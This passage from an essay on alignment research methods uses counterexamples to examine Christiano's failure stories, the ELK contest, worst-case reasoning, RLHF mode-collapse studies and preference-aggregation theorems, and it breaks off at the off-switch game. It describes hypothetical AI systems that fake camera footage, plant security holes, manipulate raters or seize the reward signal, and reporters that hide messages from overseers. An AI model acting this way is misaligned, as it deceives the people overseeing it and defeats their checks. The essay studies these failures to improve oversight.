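The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that a counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. The picture frame breaks step 1 because it won't stretch flat after losing a face, so the theorem now covers only solids that will. A pupil then puts a small cube on top of a bigger one. This solid stretches flat, but 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It breaks step 2, because the top of the big cube is now a ring, and one diagonal doesn't cut a ring in two. The teacher adds the condition that a diagonal must always divide a face into two pieces. Each counterexample makes the theorem more exact, and the conditions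 come from the proof instead of a list of known exceptions.

Sometimes nobody has stated the step that fails. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, gives an example from analysis. Cauchy claimed to have proved that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. Abel knew of a counterexample, the series sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …, and restricted the theorem to functions that can be written as power series. The restricted theorem was true but excluded many functions for which the original conclusion holds. Seidel later examined the proof and found the missing condition, now called uniform convergence.

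One might respond to the hovering hand by restricting RLHF to tasks with good camera angles. It is more useful to identify the step that failed, which requires the rater to be able to see a difference whenever two outcomes differ in value. This requirement explains why OpenAI's white lines helped, and it helps critics find other tasks where real and faked success look the same.

Currie points out, however, that once the broken step is part of the theorem, the picture frame no longer refutes it, because the theorem no longer covers picture frames. The frame still shows how little we can learn from the theorem about polyhedra in general. A mathematician can accept that limitation. But the developers of an AI system can't prevent a situation by excluding it from their claim, so they have to be able to check that the new condition holds, or make it hold. They can satisfy the condition "Raters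 can see every difference that matters" for a robot hand, but they may be unable to satisfy it when the system understands its work much better than they do.

### Christiano's search for failure stories

Christiano looks for counterexamples before anyone builds the system. In *My research methodology*, he observes that most techniques for preventing an AI from deceiving people and resisting correction depend on unsettled facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how they change as they grow. He wants a method that works however those facts turn out, so he alternates between thinking of an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it fails badly. He rejects an algorithm if it would leave its users unable to compete with developers who ignore the problem.

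This standard is very high, but he thinks it could make the work easier in some ways. Inventing one story about how an algorithm fails is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and he can use simple, extreme cases because the algorithm is supposed to handle those too.

Christiano's chain of examples starts with human feedback. An AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out a plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans that they would rate highly. This algorithm fails when the AI finds a way to make the cameras show a convincing fiction. Christiano tests such a story by adding detail to see whether it still makes sense. For example, the AI might be designing a computing cluster. It sets some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody can recognise, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker,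 and the cluster's benchmarks end up corrupted.

The next algorithm, iterated amplification, gives the human judges AI assistants, which could point out consequences of a plan that the judges had missed. Christiano groups it with debate and other methods that use AI to help people judge. In his counterexample to the whole group, an AI looks at a huge number of videos and finds a model of the world that predicts them well. The model also makes valuable predictions about things that happen off screen, such as what code a computer is running. But the search that found the model was too big to divide into pieces that an assistant or a debater could handle, so they can't help people see what the model implies about events off screen. People who refuse to use the model lose to competitors who use it, but if they do use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers off screen take over the cameras,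 and the judges would again miss this.

Imitative generalisation tries to fix this. It searches only for models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with AI assistance, and prefers a model that seems plausible to them and lets them predict the videos. If z is a candidate model, the method roughly looks for the z that maximises

log (prior plausibility of z) + log (probability of the videos given z).

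People could then use the model to work out whether someone had hacked a camera.

In Christiano's stranger counterexample to it, the best model describes the world atom by atom, and the recorded videos are easy to read straight off the simulated atoms. A person who has this model can already predict every pixel. Adding a statement about how the atoms relate to diamonds or people makes z longer, which lowers the first term but doesn't raise the second. So the search leaves out the information people need to understand what is happening.

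Christiano then found a mistake in his story. No computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself, so the story was impossible as he had told it, and the algorithm looked safe for the moment. But a more modest version of the story brought the problem back. Although the AI would have to describe some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, its concepts could still be lower-level than ours, or simply alien to us, and nothing in the scoring would reward a translation. In Lakatos's terms, the mistake was a local counterexample to Christiano's argument, because it refuted the step about exact simulation but not the conclusion.

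"Imitative generalisation" is, as Christiano says, a vague name. It covers many algorithms that differ in how they represent the models people can understand, search through them, and judge their plausibility. When he has no failure story for such a class, he looks for one that covers all of it. If the story depended on one way of searching, the proposer would only search differently. A story about the scoring applies to every version that scores models in this way, and from it the designer of the next algorithm can see what to change. Christiano moved from human feedback to amplification, and then to imitative generalisation, in this way.

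If he can't find a failure story for a class, he specifies the algorithm in more detail and tries again. If every algorithm seems to fail and he can't think of a new one, he checks whether the stories contradict anything he knows about the world. If one does, he can discard it and write down the assumption that rules it out. He would count it as success to find a precise algorithm that nobody could tell a failure story about, though he would still want to build and test it. He would also count it as success to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible.

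### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, then consisting of Christiano and Mark Xu, invited the public to enter a contest on ELK, the problem that Soares later covered in his survey. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, summarises the example that entrants worked on. An AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating traps and other controls. The aim is to train the AI to report truthfully whether a robber has taken the diamond.

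A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a reporter reads the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state represents about the vault, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Entrants had to find a training method that would produce the translator even if the simulator were much simpler and faster to run.

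Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy could win between $5,000 and $50,000 if it handled every counterexample already published, so that breaking it would require a new one. An entry could therefore win without solving the problem. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people to hire.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round produced 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and that eight of them won a total of $70,000. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals for the whole contest. The organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. They grouped about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples that broke them.

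One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, whereas the translator's answers also depend on what really happened. But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, then answer according to that story. Its answers can then vary as much as any of these proposals requires and still be unrelated to the truth.

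A second family of proposals aimed to recognise the simulator by its contents. A reporter that works out what people will believe must contain something like a model of people, so another program might detect or use that model. The counterexample is a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but is too convoluted for any other program to exploit. Two further entries instead penalised reporters that could easily be adapted to work with other predictors, but the same counterexample defeats them.

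The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task. In the simplest counterexample, the reporter gives people false answers while encoding information for the second AI in its choice of words. Entrants blocked this by stripping out the wording, or by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center then proposed a harder case, in which the reporter hides its message in facts that can't be determined from the video, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Trainers can avoid questions about the moon, but when somebody may have tampered with the camera, much about the vault is just as uncertain, and the reporter can use that instead. The organisers regarded this as a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go, so they gave these entries prizes.

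Another winning entry, by Sam Marks, used continuity. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The vault is in nearly the same state as on the ninth attempt, so the translator's answers barely change, while the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". A trainer could penalise sudden switches. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely alter its internal state but greatly alter the world it describes, so the honest translator's answers would switch suddenly and be penalised.

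Several of these counterexamples rest on the same assumption, that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. A slightly more complicated simulator can then pass the new check and still be simpler and faster than the translator. This is why a handful of counterexamples could defeat so many entries.

Deciding which proposals a counterexample defeated took judgement. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two sketchy proposals that the organisers thought existing counterexamples already covered, and asked the organisers to explain why. The organisers admitted that they made "fuzzy judgment calls" and that their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. They warned that the lack of a prize was not a reliable sign that an idea was worthless.

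### Four tests of generality

These examples suggest four questions to ask about a counterexample that supposedly defeats a whole family:

1. Which assumption does it exploit?
2. Does every member of the family make that assumption?
3. Does the case survive the obvious repairs?
4. Is there a recipe for making more cases like it?

A critic who finds a failure but can't name the assumption behind it doesn't know how far the failure extends. Wen and colleagues' experiment has this problem, because the shortened stories can't fully explain its result. Until someone identifies the feature of the setup that explains it, nobody can tell which other setups share the fault.

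The hovering hand exploits a clear but narrow assumption, since RLHF for a chatbot has no camera angle to get wrong. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, describes a much wider assumption in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. When people teach an AI by giving it feedback, any feedback that fits the goal they have in mind also fits the goal of getting good feedback. An AI with that second goal may manipulate the people or seize control of the reward signal. Every method that relies on feedback alone is open to this problem. Demski's claim is that the feedback can't rule it out, and Demski stresses that this isn't a prediction that such systems will go wrong.

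He also describes a repair proposed by Everitt and colleagues, in which people give feedback on imagined situations as well as the current one, so that they can mark "the AI tampers with its own reward" as bad before it ever happens. This works against the simplest form of the problem. But if people somewhere else are judging the imagined situations, the AI could try to manipulate them instead. The counterexample therefore survives in a changed form, as the low-level physics story did. The counterexample about a hidden code in the reporter's choice of words didn't survive, and its author had to find another. A critic should try the repairs that the proposer is likely to think of before claiming to have defeated a whole family, because otherwise the proposer will soon try them.

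With the scrambled simulator, a critic can take any dishonest reporter that the new check would catch and scramble it until the check no longer catches it. This recipe lets the critic make a new counterexample for each method, including methods nobody has proposed yet, so they don't need one case that defeats every method. Obfuscated arguments, a later problem for debate, were also of this kind. Such a recipe still depends on assumptions. Scrambling doesn't work against a method that makes honest translation the easier option, so a method like that belongs to a different family.

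A counterexample can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. The sentence-storing predictor exploits a clear assumption that every continuity method seems to need, and the Alignment Research Center hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoids the problem. But the counterexample depends on a guess about how predictors store knowledge. Showing that real predictors don't work that way would rescue the family, at least for those predictors.

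### Do exotic cases prove anything?

No neural network models the world atom by atom, and hardly anyone expects one to send secret messages about the dark side of the moon. Many people therefore doubt that these stories have much to do with real systems. (Yudkowsky's complaint was the opposite. He objected to Christiano calling this sort of failure strange, because he considers it the default.)

In *My research methodology*, Christiano agrees that real networks won't think in such simple ways, but he expects powerful ones to do things that resemble logical deduction or modelling physics at some level. He doubts that a method that fails on simple thinking would work on complicated thinking, because he hasn't seen any method that is safe because of complexity. A bigger, messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout.

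This is reasonable for methods that need every part of a network to work as intended. It is weaker as a general rule, because someone might yet find a method that benefits from complexity. Christiano also sets a low bar for his stories. When Shah asked how he decides that one is convincing enough to make him change the algorithm, he answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". That standard suits someone looking for an algorithm with no known failures, who loses only some time by rejecting a good one. It would be a bad rule for a funder deciding which research to stop.

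Demski offers a different defence in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The original ELK document presented the research as a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes plans, and a Breaker, who looks for counterexamples. Demski treats this as a cooperative game in which the Builder guards against rejecting good plans and the Breaker guards against accepting bad ones. The game doesn't have to be about the worst case. If the Builder claims only that a plan will probably work, an unlikely counterexample barely weakens the claim, and the Builder can answer it by stating why it is unlikely. Suppose a plan needs at least one of several coin flips to come up heads. The Breaker can object that they might all come up tails. With ten coins this happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be far too often if the result is a catastrophe, but with a billion coins the chance is small enough to ignore.

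He adds that an improbable case may be one of many. If the Breaker could obviously describe a hundred others like it, together they may be too probable to dismiss. This applies the recipe question to a claim about what usually happens.

Demski thinks a good counterexample should rule out as many similar plans as possible. He concludes that if the Breaker's best objection is a minor technical one, the plan has probably passed the informal stage and deserves to be stated more precisely. Technical faults are still worth reporting, but they don't show that the whole approach is doomed, even if the Breaker has a vague feeling that it is.

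Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, objected that the game leads researchers to treat one speculative danger after another as certain, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave the example of a network that learns first by imitation and then from rewards for approaching a diamond. It might come to want diamonds or whatever the training process rewards. Turner guessed that it wouldn't have a detailed model of its own training at that stage, and so would learn to want diamonds. He wasn't certain, but he thought that experiments could narrow the question down. In his experience, people playing the game concluded that simple reinforcement learning won't work, when they should have asked under what conditions it would.

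Demski replied that the Builder can make this argument, and that if the Breaker exposes an assumption that an experiment could test, the Builder can run the experiment next. Turner largely accepted this, and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about how much the experiments would show. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because he doesn't see how to confidently extend results from today's systems to far more capable ones.

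I think Turner's complaint is fair when a critic goes from saying that a failure might happen to rejecting the whole family of proposals. A counterexample that depends on an open empirical question defeats the claim that a method always works, but leaves open whether it works in the systems people will build. But the Breaker's case survives his diamond example as a question about which networks learn which goal, and someone still has to answer that question before relying on the method.

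In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris observes that people assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse them. Each reason calls for a different reply to someone who says that a case is far-fetched.

The rarity of a bad case doesn't make a proposal safe if something is searching for that case. A team of ten clever people checking a hostile AI's plans will miss something, because the AI will look for a plan they would miss. Blocking most of its harmful options achieves little if it can find one that remains.

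The training process, by contrast, isn't aimed at producing a hostile AI, so if only a few of the networks it might produce are hostile, the chance of getting one is small. Shlegeris had got this point wrong, which is an easy mistake because both arguments can concern the same AI at different times. If hostile networks are rare, their possibility is a weak objection to a training method, but once one exists, even a rare gap in the monitoring is a strong objection to the monitoring.

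Other reasons for assuming the worst aren't predictions. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a system that is safe under that assumption is also safe in easier conditions. Some researchers think things will probably go well but work on the bad scenarios because their effort matters more there. Others try to eliminate many unlikely problems, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data, because any one of them could cause a disaster. In each case, researchers can agree that the scenario is unlikely and keep working on it, but they can't then cite it as evidence that somebody else's proposal will fail.

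The arguments differ in whether they claim that something always happens or usually happens. An adversary chooses which case comes up, so it can turn a claim about most cases into a claim about the worst one. A reviewer of the post complained that it only lists things to say when challenged, without explaining any deep difference between the arguments.

One commenter under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible, and had more hope that assumptions based on experiments would continue to hold as AI improved. Another pointed out that this depends on the goal. In the worst case, no program can make good predictions, but a program can still guarantee to do nearly as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies. Getting a robot not to deliberately murder its owner might be a reasonable goal of this second sort.

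A counterexample that would defeat any method gives no reason to prefer a rival to the proposal under attack. Christiano considers this a serious risk for his own approach. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%, and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. A counterexample that defeats every method might still be a reason not to build the system. In Demski's comparison, someone with no training has one day to design a bridge that won't fall down, and their best option is probably to hand in no design.

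## Misidentified and outdated versions: criticism of RLHF

Christiano can decide how the imaginary systems in his failure stories were produced, but a critic who starts from the behaviour of a real system has to find out which method produced it, and developers often don't say. In one well-known case, a critic blamed RLHF for the behaviour of a model that had not been trained with it.

### "Are bugs real?"

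In November 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a post called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", since retitled *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse is a model's tendency to keep giving the same few answers when many would be acceptable. The post compares two OpenAI language models. One, davinci, was a base model, trained only to predict text. OpenAI had trained the other, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions as well.

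Janus asked the base model and text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" The base model's answers varied, but text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to the question, often assigning each successive word a probability above 99%. Janus then rewrote part of the answer, for example to say that some people naively mistake shadows for substance. The model incorporated the new text but still ended with the same sentence, which said that it is up to the individual to decide whether to believe that bugs are real.

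When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Rewording the prompt changed text-davinci-002's favourite, usually to 33 or 42, and the favourite's probability ranged from 10% to 70%. Even when the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, the model still favoured some outcomes. Janus doubted that any human rater had wanted this. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed little at 1.4, and at 1.9 the answers soon became incoherent.

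Later that month Janus learned from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Janus removed RLHF from the title, added a correction at the top of the post, and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post said this model was trained with RLHF.

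The correction also tries to explain how the mistake spread. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and may have taken their silence as confirmation because some of them seemed likely to know. Many others believed the same thing. OpenAI had published a paper on training its InstructGPT models with RLHF, and people assumed that text-davinci-002 was one of them, although a side note on OpenAI's blog said that the versions offered to developers used a "similar but slightly different" method. RLHF was also a satisfying explanation, because a model that learns only to predict text should be unsure whenever the text could continue in many ways, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best.

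Janus's criticism wasn't even a weak man, because text-davinci-002 wasn't trained with RLHF. OpenAI had collected human feedback but didn't train the model against a reward model. An objection to human ratings could still apply, but Janus's explanation depended on reinforcement learning. That explanation could hold only indirectly, because some of the top-rated outputs used for fine-tuning came from earlier models. If those models had been through RLHF, the fine-tuning might have copied their habits.

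The post included two examples of models trained for too long against a reward model. One was an OpenAI summariser that wrote every summary to the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees". Christiano supplied the other, a model rewarded for positive sentiment that steered every story to a wedding party. At least once it abandoned the story and started a new one about a wedding. So the general claim about RLHF had some support from the start, though only from models whose training had gone wrong.

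### The follow-up from the same company

By March 2023 OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which did use RLHF, so Conjecture could compare a base model, a fine-tuned model and an RLHF model. For the comparison, published as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the team measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of one. They used Janus's random-number prompt, a similar one set in a conversation with an AI assistant, a request for a number "uniformly at random", and imitations of a Python session and a command line.

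The RLHF model did not collapse to 97. The base model had the lowest entropy of the three models on the "uniformly at random" prompt, and there was no sign across four of the prompts that base models generally had higher entropy.

The team also repeated one of Janus's story experiments, in which a chatbot hires a lawyer through a Google engineer. Janus had found it bizarre that text-davinci-002 kept making a character walk out. In the follow-up, davinci made a character walk out in six of ten attempts. But the temperature was 0.3, which would make almost any model repetitive.

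The team suggested that RLHF might even protect variety, because it usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. This penalty limits how far entropy can fall, and ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks it. They admitted that the limit might be too loose to matter in practice.

The follow-up also misidentified a model. It first treated davinci as the base model, until commenters pointed out that both later models were built on code-davinci-002. After adding that model, one of the authors reported that, unlike davinci, it never had starkly the lowest entropy. The story experiment still used davinci. A handful of prompts about numbers is also weak evidence, and OpenAI's interface showed only some of the probabilities. The GPT-4 technical report then showed that RLHF had made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, which the follow-up's team acknowledged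 as a case of RLHF lowering entropy.

One commenter thought Janus might be "right for the wrong reasons". Over hours of generating Japanese verse, the commenter had got only greeting-card sentiment from the RLHF model, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms easily. The commenter suspected the measurement, since a model can have many choices at each word and still end every story at a wedding, and suggested comparing the meanings of whole answers instead. One author had tried that, but the tool rated similar answers as far apart. The author also said the post wasn't meant to deny mode collapse.

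### Which stage of training reduces variety?

Some developers now release a copy of their model after every stage of training, so researchers no longer have to guess how those models were made. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 such copies from the Olmo 3 family. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

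The models all start from the same base and are trained in three ways. The Think models first learn to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other AI models. The Instruct models start from the first Think model and train on examples from a wider range of sources. Both are then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

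| Route | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, the kind of training text-davinci-002 had. If reinforcement learning inherently destroyed variety, RL-Zero should have lost far more than it did. But the results don't favour Conjecture's explanation either, since the last stage of the Think and Instruct routes has no KL penalty and still changed diversity by only about 5 points.

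The results do support the commenter's suspicion about measurement. In the story-writing task, the Think models' variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. Measuring only the wording would have suggested that the stories had become more diverse.

Results for the older OLMo-2 family vary with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that imitation narrowed the 7-billion-parameter model's story writing by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, while in the 13-billion-parameter model imitation narrowed it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found in preregistered tests that the smaller model's diversity fell at every stage. Imitation does not always narrow a model, however. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model's answers can be too varied or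 too uniform, and fine-tuning can correct both.

None of the Olmo 3 routes is RLHF in the strict sense, because none optimises against a reward model fitted to human judgements. To assess strict RLHF, we need experiments with PPO, its usual reinforcement learning algorithm. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), a Llama model learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. The diversity of meaning in its summaries was 0.46 after imitation alone, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. But when the imitation stage used news articles, diversity was 0.30 or 0.31 with every method. *Beyond Surface Alignment* found a much smaller effect. PPO and DPO each narrowed the model by about 7 or 8% beyond what imitation had already done.

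A controlled experiment by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, gives clearer causal evidence. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. Under RLHF, DPO and imitation, more training made the favoured side more dominant and made the model worse at taking the other side when told to. With RLHF and DPO, weakening the KL penalty also made this worse. The effects extended to topics left out of the training. The training signal was one-sided by design, so the experiment shows that RLHF can have these effects but doesn't measure how much it has affected any commercial model.

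Janus was therefore right that RLHF can narrow a model, though text-davinci-002 was not evidence for it. The follow-up was right that RLHF isn't special in this. How much each training stage narrows a model depends heavily on the data and on what earlier stages did.

### The raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for a cause in the human ratings. They think people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, even when it is no better. They model a rating as

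reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model),

plus some noise. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical text.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers in a public dataset where people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and the typical one may be more helpful.

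The next step is mathematical. RLHF maximises the reward minus β times the KL penalty. With the reward above, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model tells the first twice as often as the second. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the trained model tells the first joke four times as often as the second. A weaker penalty widens the gap. So even a perfect reward model trained on these ratings would lead to some collapse.

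A preference for typical text among raters could also explain mode collapse in text-davinci-002. If raters have this preference, the outputs they gave top marks were probably more typical than the rest, and fine-tuning on them would narrow the model without any reinforcement learning. This can't be the whole explanation of mode collapse, however, because the Think models lost most of their variety by imitating two other AI models, with no human raters involved at that stage.

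Later models still show the pattern that Janus noticed. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, asked 100 times to name a US state, said California 95 times. Several newer models also gave lopsided results when asked to roll a die. The paper's remedy is to ask for several answers at once, each with a probability. With this kind of prompt, California came up only 5 times, alongside 19 other states, and the die rolls became nearly even. In creative writing, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

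### Flaws of practice and flaws of the approach

Casper and colleagues classify mode collapse as tractable. They attribute it partly to the switch from predicting text, which rewards matching the whole range of likely continuations, to reinforcement learning, which rewards producing the highest-scoring one. They add that narrowing the range of outputs can be useful. For example, a model that is 90% sure of an answer should say "probably" every time, instead of "yes" nine times out of ten.

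That classification has held up well. Broader data helps, since the Instruct models regained a median of 40% of the diversity that the first Think model had lost. Prompting also helps, and in principle a developer could estimate α and subtract the credit for typicality from the reward. None of these fixes requires giving up RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made only when the model is used can't fix the collapse, but they tested only switching off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning, not asking for a set of answers with probabilities.

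A tractable problem can still go unsolved for years, and developers may have little reason to fix the loss of variety. In the story-writing task, the Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, even though their stories were more alike. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety and won only about half the time. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues considered only correct solutions.

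Casper and colleagues claim that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society, and they list this among RLHF's fundamental problems. In the studies they cite, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63 to 77% of the time. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

RLHF can amplify a majority preference far beyond its actual margin. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model gives both equally often. A reward model that fits these votes exactly scores A higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the trained model gives A and B in the ratio (55/45)¹⁰, so A appears 88% of the time. At β = 0.05, A appears 98% of the time.

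The claim about a single reward is sound, but their definition of RLHF doesn't require one. A developer could fit a separate reward model to each group of raters, optimise a policy against some combination of those models, and still be doing RLHF. Casper and colleagues themselves say that modelling several evaluators can reduce the majority-rule problem. Dierking and colleagues propose another fix that keeps the single reward but requires the policy to express each perspective in a chosen proportion. In their tests, this raised the reward on one cultural dimension and brought the mix of views on another closer to its target.

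The problem is therefore fundamental to RLHF with one pooled reward, but other versions of RLHF can avoid it. No version can determine which groups to count or how much weight each should get. Every other way of training a single model for many people requires the same choice, so this limitation is no reason to prefer a rival method.

### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Several recent theorems say that RLHF can't represent everyone's preferences. A clear example is in Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. It makes these main assumptions:

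- several annotators, whose preferences may differ, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt;
- the developer pools their choices without keeping track of who made them;
- a single number for each answer has to account for all the pooled choices.

Suppose three annotators rank three answers. The first ranks them 1, 2, 3, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 3, 1, 2. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. Under the usual formula for comparisons, a two-thirds preference requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps add up to about 2.08, so answer 1 would have to score that much more than itself, which is impossible. The single reward that fits best gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison.

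The new part of the result is about how the reward model represents answers. It turns each answer into a list of features, and answers with the same features must get the same score. If the features are crude, answers 1 and 3 may have the same ones, so the model has to predict 50% although only a third of the annotators prefer 1 to 3. Richer features remove that error, but the model then has to fit the whole cycle, which no set of scores can do. Dong and colleagues prove that the reward model's total error is exactly the sum of these two errors, one from crude features and one from the cycle. Under some technical conditions, as the features get richer, the minimum for the first error falls and the minimum for the second rises. On real data, including preferences among jokes and kinds of sushi, the total was often lowest when the features were neither the crudest nor the richest. A version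 of the theorem covers DPO.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also studies cycles in people's combined preferences, and Dong and colleagues cite work showing that, under general assumptions about preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. But the harm to the reward model depends on how common and how lopsided the cycles are. If nearly everyone agrees that one answer is better than the rest, a few cycles among the other answers may do little harm.

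The theorem meets most of the four tests of generality. Its assumptions are explicit, and anyone can build new cases by mixing annotators with rotated rankings. But some repairs avoid the problem. One is to train separate reward models for separate groups, so that their preferences aren't pooled. Another is Nash learning, which drops scores and looks for a policy that no rival would beat in head-to-head comparisons. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that Nash learning also has a better guarantee than RLHF on people's average satisfaction. It is doubtful that Nash learning still counts as RLHF, since it has no reward model in the usual sense.

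A pipeline that pools the choices of many crowd workers into one score meets the theorem's assumptions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems doesn't, because a program checks the answers and there are no preferences to pool. Part of the Instruct models' DPO data came from an AI judge. If a single judge has consistent preferences, one score can represent them exactly, and the theorem poses no problem for that data. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage used no new human labels, so the theorem would apply to the earlier fitting of the reward model.

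Broader impossibility claims need the same scrutiny. In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse values, practical to train and robust to attack at the same time. They call a system representative if the reward model's estimate of its value is close to its average value across the population. A system could meet this definition while serving 90% of people very well and being useless to the other 10%, as long as the estimate of the average was accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't address the neglect of minorities, which is the paper's main motivation. It also requires robustness to an unlimited range of attacks and changes in circumstances. Developers don't promise that, and Sahoo and colleagues themselves suggest defending only against plausible threats.

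### When the objection still applies

"Plain RLHF", meaning human comparisons, one reward model and one round of optimisation, now poorly describes how developers train leading models. RLHF is only the last of several training stages for Rufus-Air and ZAYA1-8B, and Mellum2's training does not include it.

An objection to plain RLHF still applies to a pipeline if some stage trains the model using a reward model learned from people's preferences and later stages don't undo the effect. In Rufus-Air, for example, no later stage could correct a policy that had learned to game the reward model. An objection to majority rule applies much more to how a chatbot discusses politics than to how it solves equations, even if both abilities come from the same pipeline.

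The order of the training stages also changes how much harm a flaw can do. DPO narrowed the Think models' outputs much less than the Instruct models', because imitation training had already removed most of the Think models' range. A critic who measured only one of these groups could therefore conclude that preference training is nearly harmless or that it is quite harmful, depending on the group.

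Human preferences can also enter training indirectly. The AI judge that helped choose the Instruct models' preference pairs was a GPT model. If human raters had shaped that judge's preferences, the pairs could pass them on to Olmo 3, just as text-davinci-002 may have picked up tendencies from the earlier models whose outputs it was trained to imitate. A critic can't tell from the names of the training stages whether this happened. Finding out would require training the same model on pairs from different judges and comparing the results.

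## Toy models: the off-switch game and its critics

A toy model's assumptions fit on a page, so it is clear how the model works, and critics argue about whether its results apply to systems that people might build. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses such a model to argue that a robot will let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want.

The argument connects value learning to corrigibility. It relies on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game introduced in 2016 in which only the human knows the shared goal. Many researchers now call this an assistance game, and the off-switch game is a very small example of one.

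### What the robot gains by asking

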